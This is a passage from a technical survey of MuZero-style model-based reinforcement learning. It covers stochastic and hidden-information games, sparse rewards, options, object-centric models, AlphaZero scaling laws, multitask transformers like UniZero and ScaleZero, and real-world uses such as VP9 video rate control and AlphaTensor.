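Hubert and colleagues also used a benchmark that adds delays, noise and missing observations to such tasks. Sampled MuZero beat three model-free methods in 10 of the 12 cases, but its scores fell sharply from the easy versions to the hard ones. The table gives its scores, with those of the best model-free method in brackets.

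| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 861 (734) | 517 (399) | 245 (138) |
| Walker | 960 (512) | 449 (94) | 71 (63) |
| Quadruped | 987 (866) | 946 (466) | 348 (352) |
| Humanoid | 289 (103) | 109 (1.3) | 1.2 (1.4) |

Sampling makes the number of actions manageable, but on the hardest humanoid task the agent learned almost nothing. The agent's dynamics function was still deterministic, which may be part of the reason.

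### Moves followed by a dice roll

The original dynamics function g returns one hidden state for each action. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions to future work. A single state can still lead to the correct average value over the random outcomes, but the search goes wrong when the player can see the outcome before choosing the next action.

A player can take 6 points for certain or gamble. In the gamble, the player sees a coin land and then either doubles or passes. Doubling wins 10 points on heads and loses 10 on tails, while passing earns nothing. The best way to play the gamble is to double on heads and pass on tails, which earns 5 points on average, so the certain 6 points are better.

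MuZero's model has one hidden state for "the coin has landed", whichever way it fell. From that state, g predicts the average reward that followed each action in the agent's records. Early in training, the agent doubles at random, so the predicted reward for doubling is 0. Once the agent has learned to double only on heads, every double in recent records has won, and the prediction becomes +10. The search now contains a branch in which the gamble always yields 10, as if the agent could choose how the coin lands. As more simulations follow that branch, the gamble's average value rises above 6 and the agent wrongly chooses the gamble.

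DeepMind's repair, Stochastic MuZero, appeared in 2022 in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*. It splits each step of the model in two:

afterstate = φ(s, a)

(r, s′) = g(afterstate, c)

An *afterstate* is the situation after the agent has acted but before the random event that follows. In the puzzle game 2048, the player slides numbered tiles across a 4×4 grid and equal tiles merge, then a new tile appears in a random empty square. The afterstate is the grid before the new tile appears. The *chance code* c is a label from a fixed set, given to g to identify which of the possible outcomes happened.

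The codes are learned during training rather than defined by programmers. An encoder network assigns a code to the real next observation, and g uses the code to predict what follows. Choosing a code is a discrete step, so backpropagation has to use an approximate gradient there. Another network learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate alone. The search has no access to the next observation, so it draws codes from these predicted probabilities, as He (2022) describes. It still chooses the agent's actions by the usual rule.

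In the coin game, the gamble now leads to an afterstate with two codes. The search selects doubling in the heads branch and passing in the tails branch, and the average is 5. Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, had already built a search over both actions and learned codes for the environment's response.

Stochastic MuZero clearly outperformed the original MuZero in 2048 and backgammon. It matched or exceeded the best earlier programs in both games, including ones that used an exact simulator of the game and its random events. In Go, which has no chance events, it played as well as the original.

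Modelling chance uses up simulations. Two dice have 21 distinguishable rolls, so even if 50 simulations all started with the same backgammon move, each roll would come up only two or three times on average. Learning a model that draws random outcomes also carries a risk, identified by Voelcker and colleagues, that the loss will favour models with too little randomness.

### Cards the opponent holds

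A poker player decides when to bet based on cards the opponent cannot see, so hidden cards differ from a chance event such as a die roll. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address games such as poker.

A tiny version of poker shows why. Two players each put one chip in the pot. The first player receives a winning or a losing card with equal probability, looks at it, and may bet one more chip. The second player sees only the bet and must call or fold. Compared with folding, calling loses one chip against a winning card and gains three against a losing one.

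Suppose the first player always bets with a winning card. Calling is then worth −1 if the first player never bluffs and +1 if they bluff with every losing card, even though the table, the chips and the second player's information are the same in both cases. The value of calling therefore depends on what the first player would have done with a card they may not be holding, so a search cannot find a fixed value for a single hidden state that represents the current situation.

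MuZero's search has a second problem here, because it settles on the best action it finds, while good play in this game requires mixing actions. If the second player always folds, the first can bluff every time, and if the second always calls, the first will bet only with winning cards. The second player should call two-thirds of the time, and the first should bluff with a third of the losing cards. These rates form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing, because calling and folding are worth the same, as are bluffing and not bluffing.

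Methods for such games therefore search over beliefs about the hidden information. Student of Games, which researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2023, keeps a probability for every hand each player could hold (1,326 in Texas hold'em), given the public cards and bets. The network takes these probabilities as input and returns a value for each possible hand instead of a single value for the position. The search repeatedly shifts each player's policy towards actions that would have done better against the other's current policy. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these policies approaches an equilibrium.

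Student of Games plays poker and the board game Scotland Yard as well as chess and Go, though it is weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go. It also needs the exact rules. A learned model that replaced them would have to predict how both players' beliefs change after each action. LAMIR, which Ondřej Kubíček and Viliam Lisý introduced in 2025, is a step towards such a model. It learns a simplified model of a game with hidden information from play and uses it to look ahead, grouping situations together to keep the search small.

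### Rewards the agent has never seen

Some Atari games defeated MuZero even though they have few actions and almost no randomness.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 2,061 | 0 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 1,971 | 0.4 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, jump gaps and avoid a skull before earning any points. If the agent has never got that far, every reward in its replay buffer is 0 and every value target is close to 0. The model with the lowest loss then predicts rewards and values of about 0 everywhere, which is accurate for all the data the agent has.

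A search in this model has no values to compare, so only the selection rule's bonus based on the policy prior distinguishes between actions. The visit counts end up roughly proportional to the prior, and adding simulations only makes them match it more closely. The search policy used as the training target is then nearly the same as the network's current policy, so the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero. Apart from random noise at the root, the agent keeps behaving as it did before.

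Random play is unlikely to find a distant reward. If the first reward required ten exact choices in a row from 18 actions, a random player would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. MuZero's 20 billion training frames contain only 5 billion decisions. Real games allow more room for error, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the distance to the reward.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested MuZero starting from positions that human experts had reached. It scored 57 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 21 in Venture, compared with 25 and 18 for random play. In Pitfall it scored −801, worse than random. R2D2, which has no learned model or tree search, found some of the rewards in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, so MuZero's main fault is probably how it explores. Agent57 later passed the human benchmark even in these games, helped by an added reward for exploring.

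Another way to supply missing rewards is *potential-based reward shaping*. A programmer gives each situation s a number Φ(s) that estimates progress, and the agent earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. With no discount and potentials of 0, 3, 5 and finally 0, the extra rewards are 3, 2 and −5. They guide the agent but add up to zero, so they don't change which policy is best. Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, tried adding such rewards either during the search or through extra network outputs. But someone has to know what progress looks like, and MuZero was meant to do without that kind of knowledge.

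### Planning several moves at a time

A reward 30 steps away might be easier to find if each branch of the search tree covered several steps. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gave MuZero this ability through *options*, which are sequences of actions that the agent treats as one. The number of possible options grows as fast as a full search tree, so OptionZero considers only the option the agent is most likely to follow in each situation.

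Suppose the most likely action at each of the next four steps has a probability of 0.8. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.64 for the first two actions, 0.512 for the first three and 0.41 for all four. OptionZero extends the option as long as the product stays above 0.5, so here the option has three actions. An extra output of the prediction function f is trained to give the whole sequence at once, with a "stop" signal where it should end. If the product for the first two actions is not above 0.5, there is no option and the search works as usual.

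The dynamics function g also changes to accept either one action or a whole option, and it returns the hidden state at the end together with the total discounted reward along the way. An option of six actions therefore needs one run of g instead of six. When the search selects an action that begins the current option, it compares that action with the full option using the usual selection score. The agent can then play the whole option in the real game without searching again between actions.

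The shortest route through a small maze took at least 30 single actions, and the trained agent covered it with four options. Huang and colleagues then trained agents on 26 Atari games.

| Longest option allowed | Mean score | Median score | Average tree depth | Games better than with single actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as MuZero) | 923% | 328% | 14.5 | – |
| 3 | 1,054% | 392% | 20.7 | 20 |
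| 6 | 1,026% | 330% | 24.9 | 17 |

The trees became deeper with the same number of simulations, and scores improved in most games. In Hero, the score rose from 13,568 to 19,919 with options of up to six actions. In one of these options, the agent plants a bomb, moves clear of the blast and returns. In Bank Heist, the score fell from 1,098 to 907. Huang and colleagues suspect that the dynamics function has trouble learning the effects of many different options, which would also explain why a limit of six actions did no better overall than a limit of three.

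OptionZero doesn't solve the problem of distant rewards. About three-quarters of the options it used repeated a single action, and even six actions last only 0.4 seconds. It also learns its options from the actions it already tends to take, which doesn't encourage exploration. The 26 games did not include Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall or Venture, but they did include Private Eye, another game with rare rewards. The three agents scored 117, 91 and 83 there, compared with 64,169 for the human tester.

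### Hidden states made of objects

Rare rewards also make it harder to learn what matters on the screen. An agent that rarely reaches a goal has few chances to discover, for example, that it should attend to the red square and ignore the blue circles. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) tried to make this easier with COMET, an agent whose hidden state is a list of objects.

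COMET starts with an encoder that divides an image into *slots*, vectors that should each describe one object, with one more for the background. The encoder learns this from unlabeled images collected during random play and then stays fixed, whereas MuZero keeps training its representation function.

A transformer then predicts how each slot will change. COMET attaches the action to every slot separately, so the same push can affect a nearby block but not a distant one. An earlier design, which had to generate all the new slots from a single vector for the action, performed poorly. COMET's loss includes the usual terms for reward, value and policy, plus a term that compares the predicted slots with those the encoder extracts from the next image.

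When COMET computes a policy or a value, it gives each object a relevance score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the attention the object receives by this score. Suppose the output token puts 0.2 of its attention on itself, 0.3 on a target block and 0.5 on a distractor. With relevance scores of 0.9 for the block and 0.1 for the distractor, these weights become 0.2, 0.27 and 0.05. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the block has 52% of the attention and the distractor 10%.

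Vakhitov and colleagues tested COMET on eight tasks, using 50 simulations per move and, for continuous actions, 20 sampled actions as in Sampled MuZero. They compared it with UniZero, a transformer-based relative of MuZero with an ordinary hidden state, and with other object-based agents. Averaged over the tasks, COMET had the highest normalised score early in training. It learned faster and finished higher than the other agents on two tasks that involve comparing objects. It only matched them on a task that involves pushing one object with another, and on one that involves shooting approaching monsters, where nearly every object matters.

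The results for robot arms were weaker. COMET did only moderately well at lifting a block and pushing a cube, probably because the encoder sometimes merged the cube with the background. OCDreamer, an agent that adds objects to Dreamer, was less affected by such mistakes. COMET's predictions also became less accurate when objects came close together, which is often when something important is about to happen. Its encoder learns from random play, so an object that appears only after a long series of correct actions may be missing from the training images.

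### Strong play that is not perfect

Board games give a reward at the end of every game, so an agent that plays itself always receives some signal, but that signal may be too weak to teach perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) trained AlphaZero on two games for which a program can calculate the best moves. The agents searched with the exact rules, so errors in a learned model could not affect their play.

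Connect Four is a solved game in which the first player can force a win. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. Chomp is an *impartial* game, meaning both players have the same moves available.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) argued that impartial games are especially hard for AlphaZero. Their example was Nim, in which players remove counters from heaps. With heaps of 1, 2 and 3, the player to move loses against perfect play. In binary, these sizes are 01, 10 and 11, and each column has an even number of ones. Removing a single counter breaks this pattern, and the next player to move can then win. A network cannot judge such a position by adding up small advantages across the board, as it often can in chess.

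In Chomp, the equivalent of this pattern is a position's *Grundy number*, the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away. A position with a Grundy number of 0 is lost for the player to move, so the winning strategy is always to leave the opponent in such a position.

Square Chomp has a simple solution, which is to leave an L shape with two equal arms and then copy the opponent's moves on the other arm. AlphaZero did this correctly throughout the sample games on square boards. Rectangular boards have no such simple solution. AZAL is AlphaZero with an extra loss that trains the policy towards the best moves found by a solver. Kong and colleagues played 60 games with each version of the agent.

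| Game | AlphaZero, best moves | AlphaZero, perfect games | AZAL, best moves | AZAL, perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 | 84.9% | 0 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 0 | 94.8% | 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 0 | 100% | 60 |

Plain AlphaZero got the opening move wrong in every rectangular Chomp game. In Connect Four, it made its first mistake on about the second move on average. The Connect Four solver prefers quick wins and slow losses, so some of the moves counted as mistakes may not have changed the result. In rectangular Chomp, however, the agent missed the winning move about half the time, so its play was weak. Showing the network the last three positions instead of one did not help.

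Kong and colleagues suggest that mistakes in self-play make AlphaZero's training targets wrong. In Connect Four, the player to move won from 14% of the positions that the solver rated as lost, because the opponent also made mistakes. AlphaZero then trains its value network to predict a win from those positions. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, since the figure was higher, at 17%, for AZAL, which chose the best move more often.

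AZAL had a perfect record on the 10×11 board, but it found a winning move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. Kong and colleagues ran training three times per setting. They did not vary the network size or search budget, so a larger search might have closed some of the gap.

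## Larger networks, more data and many tasks

*Scaling laws* are meant to answer questions such as whether a larger network or a longer search would have corrected AlphaZero's mistakes in Chomp. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts how performance changes with the resources used. Most are power laws, in which performance is proportional to x^α for some resource x and a constant exponent α. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, quadrupling the resource always doubles performance.

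For AlphaZero and MuZero, a complete law would relate playing strength to network size, experience, training compute and search budget. These quantities depend on one another, because self-play takes nearly all the compute. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, estimate it as

compute = training steps × new positions per step × simulations per move × cost of one run of the network

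If total compute is fixed, doubling the compute needed for each network evaluation requires halving either the number of positions or the amount of search per position.

### AlphaZero on small boards

Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a power law appears in them as a straight line. Suppose each player has a strength γ, and player i's expected score against player j is

γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A player three times as strong as the opponent then scores 75%. A player's Elo rating is 400 log₁₀ γ, where γ is the player's strength. If strength is proportional to x^α, multiplying x by ten therefore adds 400α points.

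Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero on Connect Four, where a player has at most seven moves to choose from, and on Pentago, where a player places a piece and then rotates a quarter of the board, which makes up to 288 moves possible. Their networks had hidden layers of 4 to 256 units, each search used 300 simulations, and they repeated each training run six times. The scaling exponents were almost the same for both games.

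| Relation | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and network size, with ample compute | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Strength and compute, at the best network size | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best network size and compute | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Making the network ten times as large adds about 350 Elo points, and using ten times the compute adds 220. In Connect Four, the trend continued until agents came within ten Elo points of a program that plays perfectly.

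The last exponent in the table follows roughly from the other two. If strength grows as N^0.88 with network size and as C^0.55 with compute, setting the two equal makes N proportional to C^(0.55/0.88), or C^0.625. This derivation is not rigorous, because the 0.88 comes from agents trained until they stopped improving, and the most efficient use of compute is to stop well before that. But the result matched the network sizes that did best in the experiments. By this rule, ten times as much compute calls for a network about 4.2 times as large, trained on about 2.4 times as many positions.

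Neumann and Gros also extended the line to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. If the same law held for Go, chess and shogi, these programs could have become stronger with the same training compute by using networks up to 100 times as large. That is a very long extrapolation from tiny networks on small boards, and DeepMind used a different type of network. Larger networks also take longer to run each simulation. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four agents the same compute per move, so that larger networks ran fewer simulations, strength rose with size only up to a point. With more compute per move, that point came at a larger network size.

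Andy Jones studied AlphaZero on Hex in 2021, using boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. From Jones's results, Neumann and Gros calculate that playing strength scales with compute with an exponent of about 1.3, or 520 Elo points for ten times the compute. They can't explain why this is so much higher than their own figure, though Jones made networks deeper as well as wider. The same compute produced weaker play on larger boards, but the decline was regular enough to predict results on larger boards from those on smaller ones.

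Jones also found that, on the 9×9 board, training with ten times as much compute could cut the search needed during play by a factor of about 15 with no loss of strength. An agent that will play many games after training should therefore use more compute for training, which happens only once.

All these agents searched with the exact rules, so enlarging AlphaZero's network can improve only its policy prior and value estimates. A larger MuZero network would also change the dynamics function, whose errors build up along each simulated path, so the exponents may well be different.

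### Where the AlphaZero law breaks down

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) ran similar experiments on checkers and on Oware, a West African game of capturing seeds. Playing strength rose with network size up to a point, then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, because Oware agents trained with different settings earned higher ratings.

Neumann and Gros looked for an explanation in how often each position occurs in self-play. The frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common position occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. In Connect Four and Pentago, nearly all the common positions are openings, because games quickly diverge. In checkers and Oware, players keep removing pieces, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become some of the most common in the training data.

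In Oware, larger networks predicted results better than smaller ones in late positions but worse in early ones. The largest network at first improved on early positions, then lost some of that ability towards the end of training, while its predictions for late positions kept improving. This may be because the training targets for openings keep changing, since the result of an opening depends on how well both sides play afterwards, whereas a late position is often already decided. Losing accuracy in openings while gaining it in endings makes the agent weaker, because search can solve most endings even with a poor network.

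The evidence for this explanation is a correlation in two games, and the pattern was much harder to see in checkers. Leaving late positions out of the training data did not fix the problem in Oware. Go and chess usually end with many pieces still on the board, so those games may not be affected. The trade-off might also do less harm in MuZero, because its search gets no exact results at the end of a game and so benefits more from accurate predictions there. Neumann and Gros tested only AlphaZero.

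### A scaling law without a model

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, fitted scaling laws to small training runs and tested them on much larger ones. Their agent, A2C, uses an ordinary policy gradient, with no model or search. They trained it on Starpilot, a spaceship game from Procgen, and on Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, fights enemies and descends through levels.

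Average scores were a poor basis for predictions, because rewards do not rise smoothly as an agent learns. Zheng and colleagues therefore turned each single-player game into a contest in which two agents play the same level and the higher score wins. An Elo rating calculated from these wins rose steadily with compute.

| Effect of ten times the compute | AlphaZero, Connect Four and Pentago | A2C, Starpilot | A2C, Craftax |
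|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in best network size | 4.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.7 times |
| Growth in experience | 2.4 times | 3.6 times | 3.7 times |
| Gain in Elo | 220 | 241 | 224 |

For A2C, network size is measured as the computation spent on each frame. The best network size grew with compute, with exponents of 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax. The best batch size also grew, with exponents of 0.39 and 0.26, while the best learning rate hardly changed. The similar Elo gains in Starpilot and Connect Four may be a coincidence, since a win means something quite different in each game.

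Zheng and colleagues fitted the Elo law to runs of up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. At 100 times that amount, its predictions were about 80 points too high in both games, an error of about 11 percentage points in the win rate. The large Craftax run set a record of 54.0%, up from the best earlier agent's 20.6%, but it used 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion.

Craftax also had an exception to the trend. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and beat it again at 10¹⁵. Between those two wins, the agents stopped fighting on the first level as they learned to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward. Zheng and colleagues suggest that replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more frames for the same compute. They conclude that some environments may have no simple scaling law.

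They leave agents with a model to future work, noting that the calculation would have to include the compute used for planning. Their review of earlier work includes the scaling laws for AlphaZero but none for MuZero, which learns its model. The closest result is from 2021, when Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's score in Ms. Pac-Man rises with the amount of data. Neumann and Gros call this a power law, although it would be logarithmic if each doubling of the data adds the same number of points. Either way, the finding covers only data, one of the four resources, and leaves out network size and search.

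### Why a larger network can learn less

In much of reinforcement learning, simply enlarging the network makes the agent worse. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces this to faults that develop during training and are more severe in larger networks. One is *plasticity loss*, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn from new data. A common symptom is a growing share of dormant neurons, whose output stays close to zero. A second fault is a collapse of the hidden layers, so that hundreds of units carry only a few independent pieces of information.

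Changing training targets make these faults more likely. With bootstrapping, a value network's targets change with every update, and so does the policy that collects its data, whereas an image classifier's labels stay fixed.

Ma and colleagues studied MR.Q, an agent with three separately trained parts. Its encoder learns to predict rewards, later hidden states and the end of an episode. Its critic estimates values by bootstrapping, and its actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. They made each part up to five times as wide and five times as deep, and tested the agent on running tasks with a simulated dog and a simulated humanoid.

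Each part needed something different:

- The encoder kept improving with size if it had layer normalisation, which keeps the outputs of each layer in a steady range, and residual connections. It could keep all its weights.
- The critic also needed *dynamic sparse training*. This leaves out 60% of the weights and regularly replaces some of those in use with others, which reduced the share of dormant neurons.
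- The actor did best with 60% of its weights left out from the start and no changes afterwards. Changing them during training made its policy unstable.

With 362 million parameters, the original MR.Q failed completely. Residual connections prevented the collapse, and the separate training methods improved the scores further.

Ma and colleagues did not test MuZero or any other agent with a tree search, so how far their results apply to MuZero can only be inferred. MuZero's functions h and g resemble MR.Q's encoder, especially in EfficientZero, which also trains them to match later observations. MuZero already has residual blocks. In Atari, the value half of f learns from bootstrapped targets, so it could suffer as the critic did. In board games it learns from final results, which depend less directly on its own estimates. The policy half learns to copy the search policy, not from a critic's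 gradient, so the actor results may not apply.

Because MuZero trains all its functions with one loss, an unstable value target could also disturb the representation function h and the dynamics function g. In MR.Q, by contrast, the critic's loss does not update the encoder. Dormant neurons have in fact appeared in a close relative of MuZero that learned several games at once.

### UniZero: one transformer for several games

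*UniZero* (2024) introduced a relative of MuZero, also called UniZero, to overcome two limits of MuZero's design. MuZero encodes only the observations at the start of each training sequence, and during play it has access only to the part of the past that its input contains. UniZero encodes every observation in a training sequence. A transformer reads the resulting hidden states and the actions in order, and uses all of them to predict the next hidden state, the reward, the policy and the value. During play, UniZero stores the transformer's intermediate results for recent steps so the tree search can reuse them.

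The benefit was clear when the agents had to remember earlier observations. In Pong, a version of MuZero with a consistency loss learned quickly from four frames at a time but failed to learn within 500,000 steps from single frames, which do not show the ball's direction. UniZero learned in both cases.

One UniZero agent learns several Atari games at once, using the same encoder and transformer for all of them and separate output layers for each. The table gives human-normalised scores over eight games.

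| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| UniZero, one agent for all eight | 46% | 41% |
| UniZero, a separate agent for each | 32% | 17% |
| MuZero, one agent for all eight | 22% | 9% |

The shared agent scored 1,003 in Alien, compared with 580 for the specialist, possibly because Alien and Ms. Pacman are both maze games. But the shared agent also had a larger network, so sharing may not account for the whole gain. Among networks with 4, 8 and 12 transformer layers, those with more layers learned faster in all eight games.

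The shared agent's advantage disappeared with more games. *UniZero* describes one agent's mean score over 26 games as comparable to that of separate agents. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) report mean scores of 31% for the shared agent and 38% for the separate ones, with medians of 16% and 21%.

### ScaleZero: separate paths through one network

Pu and colleagues also found that UniZero did not sustain its progress on all eight games. The agent mastered Pong and continued to play it well, but its scores in Seaquest and Chopper Command rose and then collapsed. At the same time, the share of dormant neurons in the transformer jumped and the hidden states grew out of control.

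They attribute this partly to conflicting gradients. Suppose Pong and Seaquest share two parameters, and the gradient of the loss is (4, 1) for Pong and (−1, 1) for Seaquest. The gradients sum to (3, 2), so gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 changes the parameters by −0.03 and −0.02. The Pong loss falls by about 0.14, but the Seaquest loss rises by about 0.01. In this way, an easy game with large gradients can undo what the network has learned about a harder one.

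Pu and colleagues tried several remedies on the eight games. Labelling each input with its game sped up early learning but did little for the harder games later. Limiting the size of the hidden states prevented the collapse but lowered the final scores. Reweighting the gradients helped in some games but made each training step about 40% slower.

A *mixture of experts* worked best. It replaces some of the transformer's layers with several smaller networks, the experts, and a router that sends each input to a few of them. If the router sends Pong and Seaquest to different experts, their gradients no longer meet in those layers. Pu and colleagues support this with a theoretical bound. Once routing has settled, the expected conflict between two games is at most about

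G · U / (a · b)

where G is the largest conflict within any one expert, the games use a and b experts, and U is the number they share. With two experts each and one in common, the bound is a quarter of G, and with none in common it is zero. The encoder and the remaining shared layers can still receive conflicting gradients.

ScaleZero combines the mixture of experts with a new image encoder. On each benchmark, Pu and colleagues compared one ScaleZero agent with UniZero agents that had each trained on a single task.

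| Benchmark | Measure | Separate UniZero agents | One ScaleZero agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | Mean | 38% | 39% |
| | Median | 21% | 16% |
| 18 simulated control tasks | Mean | 787 | 770 |
| | Median | 875 | 887 |

In four text adventures, where the agent reads descriptions and types commands, ScaleZero matched the specialists in three and scored 280 against their 295 in the fourth. On the control tasks, it was much better at swinging up a double pendulum (501 against 400) and much worse at spinning an object with a finger (574 against 811).

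One network can evidently do about as well as many specialists of the same family. But these specialists are weak in Atari compared with EfficientZero, which had a mean score of 194% when trained separately on each of the same 26 games.

Pu and colleagues also let the network grow during training. It starts by learning all the tasks. Whenever its score on a task passes a set threshold, the program stops collecting data for that task. After enough tasks are solved, or after a time limit, the program freezes the existing weights and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix:

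W = α₀W₀ + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂ + …

W₀ is the original matrix, each product BA is a correction from one stage, and the numbers α scale each part. B and A are thin, so a rank-8 correction to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has 16,000 parameters instead of a million. Training at each stage adjusts the newest correction and the weights α of the earlier parts, which protects old skills while the agent works on the unsolved tasks.

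On the control tasks, this version matched the specialists with 71.5% of the interactions the ordinary ScaleZero needed. Some of that saving must come from not practising solved tasks. The method also requires someone to decide in advance what score counts as solved, which is harder for a task no agent has done before.

### New levels and new tasks

An agent that learns many tasks together may still fail at one it has never seen. On Procgen, Anand and colleagues compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent that had the same network but no model or search. They trained both agents on 500 levels of each game and tested them on new levels. Q-learning scored 0.36, where 1 is the highest possible score. Training it to predict five steps ahead as MuZero does, still without search, raised its score to 0.45, and the full MuZero scored 0.50. About two-thirds of the gain came from learning a model, and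 the rest from using it to plan.

MuZero matched the best earlier methods with 30 million frames instead of 200 million. When it also learned to predict its own future hidden states, its score rose to 0.64. Such extra objectives hardly helped with only 10 training levels but helped a great deal with 100 or more. A test on a single fixed game could therefore fail to show their benefit.

New tasks were much harder. Anand and colleagues used Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as pushing or picking up an object. They trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks, tested them on others, and then let them practise the new tasks for 10 million steps. The table gives the success rates.

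| Agent and training | Training tasks | New tasks, no practice | New tasks, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10 tasks | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| MuZero, 10 tasks | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| Q-learning, 45 tasks | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| MuZero, 45 tasks | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |

MuZero did better than Q-learning on new tasks before any practice on them, but it still failed most of the time. Earlier training made practice only modestly more efficient than starting from scratch.

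Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons. MuZero's data comes from attempts at the training tasks, so its model may be wrong about movements that only a new task requires. The loss also trains the model mainly to capture what mattered for the old rewards. Even with a perfect model of the arm's movements, an agent would have to explore to discover what the new task rewards. If that is the obstacle, a larger or more accurate model would not be enough.

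The later multitask results leave this question open, because Pu and colleagues tested ScaleZero on the same tasks it had trained on. Zheng and colleagues did set aside 1,024 levels of each game for testing, and A2C's ratings on them rose with compute. This is evidence that more training can help with new levels, but A2C does not use a model, and the rewards in those levels followed the same rules as in training.

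## Tree search in large systems since MuZero

Results on benchmarks such as Atari and Procgen do not settle whether a learned model with explicit tree search is the design that scales. Larger systems built since 2020 provide other evidence, because their designers had to decide which parts of MuZero to keep. Some kept both the learned model and the tree search, while others kept only one.

### Compressing YouTube videos

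A VP9 video encoder gives each frame a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets how strongly to compress it. Lower numbers preserve more detail but use more bits, and the whole video has a target size. If a clip begins with someone talking and ends with fast sport, bits saved on the first half can improve the second. The standard open-source encoder, libvpx, chooses the numbers with hand-written rules. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) replaced those rules with MuZero.

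The agent receives statistics about every frame from a quick first pass over the clip, along with the size and quality of the frames encoded so far. In training, it runs 200 simulations per frame in a learned model. Running the real encoder instead would have shown the exact effect of each choice, but doing so for every simulation would presumably have been too slow.

Some clips are much harder to compress than others, so a fixed scale of rewards would suit few of them. Mandhane and colleagues instead reward the agent by comparing each attempt with its past ones. For each clip and target size, they keep running averages of the picture quality and of how far the agent overshot the target. Suppose the average quality for a clip is 38.0 decibels, with no overshoot. A new attempt receives +1 if it reaches 38.2 within the target, but −1 if it reaches 38.5 and exceeds the target. If past attempts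 overshot the target on average, a smaller overshoot receives +1 regardless of quality.

Besides MuZero's usual targets, the network had to predict several measurements of the encoding. Mandhane and colleagues found these extra losses crucial for learning a model that the search could use.

The agent was tested without search on 3,062 five-second clips at nine target sizes. Running 200 simulations per frame would be too slow for an encoder, so the agent took the number its policy gave the highest probability. One version of the agent had a slightly different reward, which also favoured smaller files.

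| | libvpx | MuZero | MuZero, adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data saved at equal PSNR | – | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| Data saved at equal VMAF | – | 0.53% | 1.88% |
| Encodings over the target | 64.0% | 20.3% | 16.1% |
| Encodings within 5% of the target | 71.3% | 84.1% | 70.1% |

The agent trained on PSNR, which measures how closely the pixels match the original. Most of the saving disappears when quality is measured with VMAF, which is designed to match viewers' judgements.

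DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported an average saving of 4% on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. Kahn (2022), in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*, reported no noticeable loss of quality. The system was therefore useful outside games. But the comparison is with hand-written rules, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from the tree or the learned model rather than from reinforcement learning in general. Dropping the search after training probably reduced performance only slightly, since Hamrick and colleagues found a small median loss when they did the same.

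### Exact consequences for algorithms and proofs

DeepMind also returned to AlphaZero's original design, in which the search uses an exact model. AlphaTensor (2022) searches for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. The game position is a block of numbers that represents the calculation still to be done. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, two fewer than the previous best. AlphaDev (2023) builds short programs one machine instruction at a time and runs them on test inputs. Some of its sorting routines were added to a widely used C++ library. Both systems use tree search during training, and their product is the algorithm they find, so no agent has to play after training.

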